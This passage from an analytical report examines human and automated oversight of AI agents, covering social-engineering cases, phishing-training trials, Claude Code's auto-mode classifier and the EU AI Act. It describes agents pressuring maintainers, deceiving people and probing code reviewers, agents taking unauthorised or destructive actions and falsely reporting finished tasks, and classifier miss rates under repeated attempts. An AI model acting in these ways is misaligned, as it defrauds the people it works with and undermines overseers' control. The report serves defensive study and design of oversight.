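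A Fedora developer who went through the account's history found nothing outright malicious. The account's owner said that someone had stolen his login details, but the developer could not confirm this. One member of the installer team remembered the agent's replies as a bit odd but plausible, and said it hadn't argued or ignored questions. So "gave in" may be too strong. The maintainer may have stopped objecting because the agent had answered each objection.

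Either way, the agent had an advantage even without making threats, because it could reply with almost no effort while a maintainer had to spend time reading and checking each reply. Smith and colleagues' AI attackers also benefited from repeating their requests.

### Human attackers with the same methods

Criminals and spies put people under this kind of pressure long before AI agents could. Their cases are useful because some of the attempts succeeded and the person deciding was often in a position much like the clerk's.

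#### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Until 2022 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. In spring 2022, two apparent users, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, started complaining on the public mailing list that updates were too slow and the project needed another maintainer.

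Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project. The complaints continued. Collin gave Tan a growing role, and by early 2023 Tan was publishing releases. In February and March 2024, Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner take control of affected computers over the internet.

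Nobody has shown that Kumar or Ens existed, and many people who have studied the case think whoever was behind Tan invented them. Collin could check Tan's code, and what he saw was good, but he had no practical way to check who Tan was or whether the impatient users were real. At that point he was deciding whether to accept help, not whether to approve a suspicious piece of code, and each complaint made it harder to carry on without help.

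In terms of the refusal rule, the complaints made a wrong refusal worse for Collin personally, since it would bring him more unpaid work and more criticism. He was already tired, so no one needed to invent a deadline to pressure him.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by luck. He noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should, and traced the delay to XZ. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers used. The human check at XZ had failed more than a year earlier, when Collin gave Tan the power to approve changes.

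#### Arup

The closest match to the clerk's Friday payment happened at Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but was then invited to a video conference with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

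This employee had noticed that something was wrong and sought confirmation, as awareness training advises, but the fraudsters had also staged the call that seemed to provide it. Hong Kong police said that the figures on the call mostly gave instructions and that there was little real interaction. An unexpected question might have exposed them, but few employees would feel comfortable testing someone who looked like their finance chief in front of colleagues.

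Secrecy mattered as much as authority in this case. If a transaction is confidential, asking a colleague about it looks like a breach of trust, so the victim is left to consult only the people the attacker has supplied. The employee could have stopped at any of the 15 transfers, but after the first, each request would have looked much like one already approved.

#### The Clorox help desk

In August 2023 someone called the IT help desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, and asked for an employee's password. Clorox had outsourced the desk to Cognizant, a technology services company. According to a lawsuit Clorox filed in July 2025, which quotes transcripts of the calls, the desk gave the caller a new password and reset other login protections without checking who was calling. The intruders then disrupted Clorox's business, and the company put its losses at about $380 million.

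If the transcripts are representative, the caller used hardly any pressure. He said he couldn't log in, and the help desk's job was to get people logged in. Clorox alleges that the procedure required staff to confirm details such as the name of the employee's manager. Cognizant responds that it had only a narrow help-desk role, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was poor. The complaint is one side's account of a dispute over a great deal of money, so Clorox probably chose the most damaging moments to include.

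Even the required check would have been weak, because an outsider can often learn the name of someone's manager. A check through a separate channel would have been better. The case also suggests that attackers use urgency and threats only when they need them.

### When the gatekeeper is an agent

Firms could hand some of these decisions to agents, which don't get tired of complaints. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases that show what might go wrong. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, with agents that had email accounts, chat, files and a persistent memory. Some agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. Others were vulnerable to people who faked an identity, and several reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

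If an impostor sends an agent a request and the agent asks "Is this really you?" in the same conversation, the impostor will answer. The agent's log will show that it followed a rule to seek confirmation, but the agent will have learned nothing. The Arup employee's video call had the same flaw, though it took the fraudsters much more work. The value of a confirmation depends on who controls the channel the answer comes through, and neither a person nor a model can tell that from how convincing the answer is.

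The researchers chose their cases to illustrate failures, though they also report some failed attacks, so the study doesn't measure how often agents are deceived. It also can't show whether an agent would have done better than Clorox's help desk. But it is evidence against assuming that replacing a person with an agent removes the risk of social engineering.

### What the refusals had in common

Only two of these human gatekeepers clearly refused, which is too few for firm conclusions. Still, the cases differ sharply in what the person relied on:

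| Case | Basis for the decision | Could the requester fake it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| myNetwork | A test of the code | Not easily | Refused |
| Matplotlib | A rule against AI contributions to the task | Only by passing as human | Refused |
| Fedora installer | The agent's explanations | Yes | Accepted, then reversed |
| XZ Utils | Useful earlier work and complaints from users | Yes | Tan gained control |
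| Arup | Faces and voices on a call | Yes | Paid |
| Clorox (as alleged) | The caller's word | Yes | Password reset |

Both refusals rested on something the requester had not supplied or could not argue away. Demir doubted himself while reading the replies but regained his confidence when he went back to the code. Shambaugh had a rule he could apply without winning an argument about quality. The Arup employee was also suspicious, possibly more so at the start than Demir was after the second account joined in, but suspicion alone did not prevent the loss of the money.

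Matplotlib's rule would have been less useful against an agent that disguised itself better. MJ Rathbun barely hid what it was, but Demir mistook Mythos 5 for a human hacker, and the Fedora agent worked under a real person's name. A rule about the requested action holds up better than one about who is asking. For example, a rule against changing account details based on an email alone applies whether the sender is a supplier, a criminal or an agent.

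Refusing also had little immediate consequence for either maintainer. A closed pull request can be reopened the next day, and no supplier stops deliveries in the meantime. Shambaugh suffered for his refusal later, but he did not know that he would when he made it. Collin, by contrast, had already been suffering for months before he accepted help, and the Arup employee would have had to defy an apparent superior.

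Hearing from other people helped the gatekeeper in one case and did harm in others. The myNetwork maintainer could weigh Demir's warning against what two invented people said. Collin and the Arup employee heard mostly from people who were probably or certainly fake. These cases complicate the lesson of Rank and Jacobson's hospital study, where nurses who could talk to colleagues mostly resisted a dangerous order, because those nurses chose whom to talk to. A second opinion is worth much less when the gatekeeper didn't ask for it, especially if it comes a few minutes after the first.

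### Which incidents become public

Like the public reports of damaged files, these incidents can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because ordinary refusals rarely become public. Some successful deceptions also stay hidden. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he investigated a half-second delay that most people would have ignored.

Uneven reporting can greatly distort the apparent catch rate. Suppose that operators face 1,000 attempts at deception and refuse 900 of them, a catch rate of 90%. If 1% of the refusals and half of the successful deceptions become public, readers will see 9 refusals and 50 deceptions, and conclude that operators catch about 15%. If only 5% of the successful deceptions become public, readers will see 9 refusals and 5 deceptions, and the apparent catch rate will be 64%. These reporting rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

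Whether an incident gets published also depends on who holds the records and whether they want to use them. Clorox had recordings of the calls and a reason to sue. Shambaugh had a blog and a story that was new at the time; later maintainers whom agents insult will get less attention. AISI had complete logs of what its agents did and a public duty to explain itself, and after the incident it searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept no log, so if they are typical, few companies could do the same for their own agents.

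Cases that involve agents are probably the hardest to count, because the people targeted may not realise an agent is involved. Demir thought he had caught a human hacker, "because it was clearly lying to me." He learned otherwise only when AISI contacted him, and AISI had learned of the attack from an alert about unusual network traffic, not from anyone on GitHub. Without that alert, the attack on myNetwork would have looked like another attempt by an unknown person to slip malware into a small project.

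## Trials of measures that protect the operator's judgement

The two maintainers who refused an agent's code both relied on something the agent could not easily fake. A firm can try to give every operator that advantage through training, better approval prompts or fixed procedures. It can also ask operators to decide less often. Researchers have tested training on tens of thousands of employees, with poor results. Fixed procedures look more promising, but very few trials have tested them.

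### Training people to spot deception

Companies usually train staff against phishing in two ways. Everyone takes an annual course, and the employer sends fake phishing emails during the year. Anyone who clicks the link in one of these emails lands on a page that explains what they missed, on the theory that people learn well from a mistake they have just made.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a 2023 trial of phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The health system randomly assigned them to five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months. People who clicked saw some kind of training page in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

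| Fake email | Untrained group clicked | Trained groups clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Traffic violation | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, which averaged 13.8%. Training therefore prevented about one click in eight. The choice of email affected click rates far more, and training made almost no difference for the most tempting one.

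Few employees got much training, because only those who clicked saw the training page, about 10% in a typical month, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Passing one test did not mean an employee would pass later ones, since 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the study.

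The annual course was compulsory, so people could not skip it by closing the page. Even so, employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

Other large trials are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues tested training pages on 14,000 employees of another organisation. Half were shown a page if they clicked on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The page may have given some of them a false sense of protection, as the warnings did in Li, Dai and colleagues' study of hijacked agents.

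Training brought a slight improvement in the group's later and smaller trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). But Ho and colleagues point out that emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well, which suggests that people benefited more from the reminder than from the lesson. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared lectures, lectures with interactive exercises and no training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm, and the results were again unfavourable to training.

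*Breaking Bad Email Habits* covers 17 simulated phishing campaigns at one organisation, where everyone who clicked saw a lesson. Of those who clicked in one campaign, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. These figures don't show whether the lesson helped or backfired, because there was no comparison group of people who clicked but did not see it.

All of these trials involved deception, but very little pressure. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) comes closer to testing pressure, since it recorded which of its 13,000 test emails used urgency or authority, but an employee who hesitated could still ignore the message, and no one phoned to hurry them. If training barely helps against a single email, it probably won't protect the clerk from an agent that answers her objections.

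### Keeping attention on the prompt

Habituation sets in partly because every prompt looks the same, so designers have tried varying how prompts look. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested this with brain scans and eye tracking, and then for three weeks on people's own phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The study tested inattention, though, and changing a prompt's appearance won't help an operator who is already paying attention but is deceived by a good forgery.

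Making people interact with the important detail seems to work better than highlighting it. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed its text. With an ordinary pop-up, people who had seen it many times were about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it only a few times. Two designs that forced people to interact with the text showed no such decline.

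#### Delays and reasons

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

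People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. This is a serious problem for approval prompts because users can often switch off prompts they dislike, and many Claude Code users have done so. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others. The AI in the experiment was sometimes wrong, but it wasn't trying to persuade anyone.

Deciding before seeing the agent's advice may also offer limited protection against a persuasive agent. The dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and some still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

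Some systems make the operator type a reason before approving, as IMDA suggests for high-risk actions. Less evidence supports this measure. Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers into a log without taking them in, and a clerk could likewise paste "checked, OK" for every request. A better design would ask for something she can only get by checking, such as an account number the supplier reads out over the phone.

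#### Planted test cases

Airport baggage screeners see real bombs so rarely that they could stop expecting them. Their X-ray machines therefore occasionally add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then immediately show whether the screener caught it.

Laboratory work supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, the same group traced most of the difference to people's threshold for reporting a target. More frequent targets made people readier to report one, which also increased false alarms, but did little to improve their ability to tell targets from other objects.

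That trade is worthwhile in an accounts department. If the clerk sees 50 payment prompts a week and one real fraud a year, adding one planted fraud a week would raise the share of harmful prompts from 0.04% to about 2%. She would delay more honest payments, but each delay costs €48, so the firm can afford many of them to stop a €48,000 loss. She would also get feedback on her decisions, which ordinary approvals almost never provide.

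Planted cases don't guarantee good results against people who hide things on purpose. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the X-ray operators were not responsible for every failure.

Still, this is the easiest of the attention measures to use against pressure. An employer can give staff practice at refusing by planting a request with a false deadline, or by following a planted request with a call from someone posing as a director. No trial seems to have done this with approval prompts.

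### Procedures that don't depend on noticing

A separate-channel check helps because it brings in new evidence. Suppose, to use invented rates, that when the clerk calls, the supplier denies having changed banks in 95% of fraudulent cases and, by mistake, in 1% of honest ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 95, and a confirmation has a ratio of about 0.05. Under the refusal rule worked out earlier, she should refuse when the ratio is above 0.5 if there is no deadline, or above about 10 if she believes the deadline. Both thresholds lie between the two ratios by a wide margin, so the call settles the decision whether or not she believes the supplier's threat.

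The evidence for these calls comes from official advice and past incidents. The FBI advises businesses to verify requests to change account details through a second channel, and to be especially wary of anyone pressing them to act quickly. No randomised trial seems to have measured how many frauds the practice stops. It can fail, as in the Arup case, where the employee sought confirmation on a video call that the fraudsters had arranged.

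#### A second approver

Requiring two people to approve a payment can catch fewer frauds than requiring one, because each may relax knowing that the other will also look. If one careful person catches 80% of frauds, two equally careful people checking independently catch 96%. But if each catches only 50%, the pair catches 75%. The pair does better than one careful person only if each still catches more than about 55%.

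In the NASA experiments, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Hospitals have had similar trouble with requiring two nurses to check a dose. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give about 5,000 doses to children and found that when the rules required an independent second check, the check was almost never independent. Usually one nurse told or showed the other what to expect. These checks were not associated with fewer errors than one nurse checking alone.

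The second approver should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably from different evidence. However, the studies tested ordinary carelessness rather than coercion. A second approver could help against coercion because an attacker has to threaten two people, but the attacker can also tell each that the other has already agreed.

#### A check that no deadline can shorten

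A firm can rule that no deadline may shorten the operator's check. This directly addresses false urgency, and it protects the operator from blame because she has no discretion. No trial has tested this rule with human operators.

Two results suggest that a written rule won't be enough. Nearly all of Hofling's nurses were ready to break the rule against telephone orders, and coercion swayed Smith and colleagues' AI code reviewers even though the reviewers' policy excluded urgency. In both cases, the person or model under pressure was able to break the rule. If the payment software won't release money until someone has recorded the call, an attacker has much less to gain by arguing with the operator.

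### An automated check in place of most prompts

Claude Code's auto mode protects the operator's attention by taking over most decisions. It checks each action in a fixed order, starting with any rules the user or employer has written, which can allow an action, block it or force a prompt. It then lets the agent read files, and edit most files in its project folder, without review. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else.

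The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. In the test Anthropic published with its description of the design, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

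The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an outsider might have planted instructions. This protects against persuasion more thoroughly than any measure for human operators described so far.

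#### What it blocks and when it asks

In auto mode, some actions stay blocked even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For most other blocks, Anthropic lets the user override the classifier by naming the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a project's history, so the user would have to say something like "force-push this branch".

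The classifier can still let through actions it is meant never to allow, because it is a model and has to recognise them first. In Anthropic's original test, 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out got through. The classifier also enforces a user's instructions, such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that these can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code applies before the classifier runs.

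When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. If the user approves the next request, auto mode resumes. If no one is there to respond, the action does not run, though the agent may continue with other work.

These limits stop an agent from trying indefinitely, but twenty attempts is a lot. If each harmful attempt had an independent 7% chance of not being blocked, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 20% after three attempts and 77% after twenty. Real attempts would resemble each other, so the true figures are probably lower. The operator also needs to know what the return to manual approval means. A prompt that appears after three blocks deserves much more suspicion than an ordinary one, but a tired user might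 take it for a glitch.

#### Outside attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get past auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over both sets combined.

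That figure may make the repairs look more effective than they were, because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to make them. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen set, the new version would miss just under 8%, so most of the improvement probably carried over to unseen attacks.

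Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode switched off, so the models resisted almost every attack without it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell from 19% without review to 6% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, which is better evidence that such a reviewer can help. All these attacks targeted software, and none also involved pressuring the user to override a block.

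### Why the miss rate ranges from 8% to 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave auto mode its harshest test, using 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the reference answers allowed, and auto mode let 115 (81%) through. The test ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reflects auto mode as it was in April 2026. The paper's main text gives no Claude Code version number.

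The classifier never reviewed the 51 unauthorised edits to the project's own records, because auto mode allows such edits by design. The agent often made them when it could not find the command for deleting something. Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier did review, it missed 64 (70%).

Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 actions that people had already recognised as wrong, which may have made them easier to catch. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they caution against comparing the two rates directly. Anthropic's sample is also small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

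A follow-up study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found another reason for the high miss rate. The researchers repeated the 128 tasks with Claude Code 2.1.311 and two competing products. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could touch, and had the products judge the same actions again.

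| Test of Claude Code | Unauthorised or dangerous actions missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' real work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% of 142 | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 70% of 91 | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% of 24 | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, permission stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

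The 54% figure is unstable, since repeated checks of the same 24 actions gave 10, 13 and 16 misses. In the direct comparison, stating the permission cut misses from 16 to 2.

Ji and colleagues regarded their reference answers as a mechanical reading of each request. Yang and colleagues' result makes that hard to accept, and much of the 81% probably measures how often auto mode failed to infer a rule that no one had stated. This is still a danger, since people do give vague instructions. But stating the permission takes little effort, and when the agents reran the tasks with it stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 attempts.

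A stronger model was not a reliable substitute. Replacing the classifier in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 to 1 but raised wrong blocks on 224 authorised actions from 23 to 134. Misses fell only because the new model refused to complete its second-stage reviews, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

#### Commands with hidden effects

A clear instruction can also have effects the user didn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to run a particular deployment tool. The tool also overwrote the project's source code, and auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had asked for. The paper proposes running the command first in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. The typical report was under 1 kilobyte, and an automated reviewer took about three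 seconds per decision with or without the report.

The same kind of report could help a person, who can't see inside a compiled program either. It would not have helped with the Friday payment, because a rehearsal would show €48,000 going to the new account but not who owns that account.

#### What still goes to a person

Some of Anthropic's customers already follow its advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode to verify each action when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has barred the classifier from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose to interview these satisfied customers, so their accounts illustrate a sensible division of work but don't show that it prevents harm.

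### The Friday payment, step by step

An accounts department could combine these measures as follows. No one has tested the whole procedure.

1. Before any request arrives, the firm limits the agent to paying accounts already on file, and takes away its permission to edit supplier records. Both limits matter. Ji and colleagues' agents edited a file when they couldn't run a command, and a payment agent could likewise replace the account number on file and then make a payment that looks routine. The payment software enforces the limits, so a persuasive invoice can't change them.

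2. On Friday, the software blocks the €48,000 transfer because the account is new. It shows the clerk the old number, the new number and the email that supplied the new one. It leaves out the agent's reasons for paying quickly.

3. The clerk calls the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived. She does not read out the new account number for the supplier to confirm. Instead, she asks which account it uses and types in the answer, and the software compares the two. She can't complete this step by clicking or by copying from the screen.

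4. A colleague checks the change without seeing what the clerk found. He asks the buyer who deals with this supplier whether it has mentioned a new bank, and looks at the bank's own name check, which banks in the euro area have had to offer since October 2025. Only changes of account need two people, so neither of them does this dozens of times a day.

5. If the supplier doesn't answer, the payment waits until Monday. Even the finance director can't release it early. The firm has told the clerk in writing that it will not blame her for a delay, which leaves anyone who threatens her with blame less to work with.

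6. If the clerk refuses, the agent cannot submit the payment again or send her more arguments. A second attempt suspends its access to payments and alerts the security team. Claude Code asks its user again after repeated blocks, but here that would send the pressure back to the person it was aimed at.

7. Every few weeks, the firm plants a false change of account, sometimes with a deadline or a call from an invented director. The software cannot pay these requests. The clerk learns the result at once, and the firm uses it to improve the procedure and not to rank its staff.

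The call costs little compared with the loss it can prevent. If each call takes €10 of the clerk's time, the calls pay for themselves by stopping one €48,000 fraud in every 4,800 calls. If each call also delayed an honest payment at a cost of €48, they would need to stop one such fraud in about every 830 calls.

If the supplier really has changed banks, the numbers will match and the payment can go out that afternoon. The procedure can still fail if the criminal has an accomplice in the supplier's office or has taken over its phone line.

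## What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act would not require the clerk's firm to adopt any of these measures for supplier payments. Its main rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only high-risk AI systems and does not apply yet. It is also written to address overseers who trust a machine too much, and has no provision for overseers who are deceived or threatened by someone.

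### Which systems Article 14 covers

A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, recruitment, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

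Most of the operators described so far fall outside Article 14 because paying suppliers and writing software are not on the list. If the clerk's firm also used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would normally be covered. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm's loss of €48,000 does not harm any of these.

Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, can also exempt a system on the list if they judge that it poses no significant risk. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make such a review worthless, and they would require providers to consider the bias before claiming the exemption. Once a system is exempt, the Act's rule on automation bias no longer applies to it.

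Article 14 was due to apply to the listed systems from August 2026. That July the EU postponed it, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

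The same law weakened a duty that does apply to the clerk's employer. Article 4 had required all providers and deployers (organisations that use AI) to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Since phishing courses have achieved so little, even the stricter duty might not have protected the clerk much.

### What the overseer must be able to do

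Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
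- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. A provider could probably comply with a monitoring screen and a stop button if the risks were modest.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate verification matters because the nurses' second checks were rarely independent. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so many of the most likely users may never have to follow it.

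### A duty to make people aware of a bias

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias, and they could not find out why lawmakers chose only this one. The article does not mention the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice.

Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness. Read literally, this duty could be met by printing a warning in the manual, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read it that way. They argue that this reading is wrong because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing doesn't meet that requirement.

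The duty also falls on the provider, who has less control over the problem than the deployer. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and how long they have. The maker of recruitment software could explain automation bias well and show each CV before the machine's score, but an employer would probably undo the benefit by giving one person 300 applications to check in an afternoon.

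Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this duty should include making overseers aware of automation bias, at least where the deployer controls its causes. Their reading is sensible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

A provider that fears a fine might also be too cautious and make its system mark nearly every output as uncertain, so that overseers overrule it more often. The extra mistakes would harm the employer and any applicant who was wrongly rejected. Lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they prefer some human error to decisions that a machine effectively makes.

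### Why a breach is hard to prove

A provider that breaks Article 14 faces a large fine, but it is hard to prove that the provider failed to make overseers aware of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. A court could treat biased decisions as evidence of the failure. However, one bad decision does not establish bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Showing bias would take an experiment with many decisions, which would be slow and expensive to run for a lawsuit.

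Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and how quickly they decided. If someone took two seconds to approve a file that takes ten minutes to read, an expert could reasonably infer that they did not read it. Frequent agreement with the machine is weaker evidence, because the machine may usually be right. An audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

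Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider counts recruitment as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may be deferring to the machine, or may think that a difference of one person isn't evidence of bias.

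A fraudulent payment is simpler in this respect, because the supplier either changed banks or did not. But it is impossible to tell from the wrong approval alone whether the clerk trusted the agent too much or was shown a forgery that would have fooled anyone.

#### A test that looks at influence

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), comes closer to addressing whether the human made any difference. Its Article 22 restricts decisions about people based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender's answer depends decisively on it, even when a person at the lender formally decides.

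Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making what the GDPR counts as automated decisions. The GDPR's test seems better than a test of awareness, because it concerns what happened to the decision. It is also hard to apply, though, because an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made up their own mind.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

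The EDPS paper examines assumptions that organisations make when they put a person in charge of an automated system, rather than interpreting the law. It finds many of these assumptions mistaken, including the assumption that the person has real authority to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Staff could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

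Another assumption is that overseers want what the safeguard is meant to achieve. Australia's Robodebt system, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, had human reviewers, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, participants were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. Telling the Robodebt staff or these participants about automation bias would not have helped much.

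Based on cases like these, the EDPS objects more broadly that an agency may use a human reviewer to justify deploying a system it would otherwise have to repair or abandon. The reviewer then has to catch subtle errors without enough time or information, and takes the blame for missing one. The paper cites Ben Green's 2022 article *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

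In 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to make sure the driver was paying attention, but prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. She was at fault, but a firm that asks someone to watch a car drive itself for hours should expect their attention to lapse.

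The European Data Protection Supervisor wants institutions to publicly evaluate and approve systems before anyone uses them, and to prohibit those that violate fundamental rights. Human oversight would then supplement a system that already works.

Defenders of human decisions can reply that these decisions serve purposes besides accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan can ask a person for reasons, explain circumstances that the data left out and challenge the answer. If the case reaches court, there is someone to question. On this view, a human decision is worth requiring even when the machine makes slightly fewer mistakes.

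The reply is convincing for appeals, in which a person considers one disputed case and hears from the people it affects. It is much less convincing for someone who approves hundreds of results a day and could not give reasons for any of them. The law can hold the organisation responsible instead of that person and still give people a right to human review. Contesting a decision helps only if someone can reverse it, which the clerk's firm may be unable to do once the money has gone.

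### Agents that wear down their overseers

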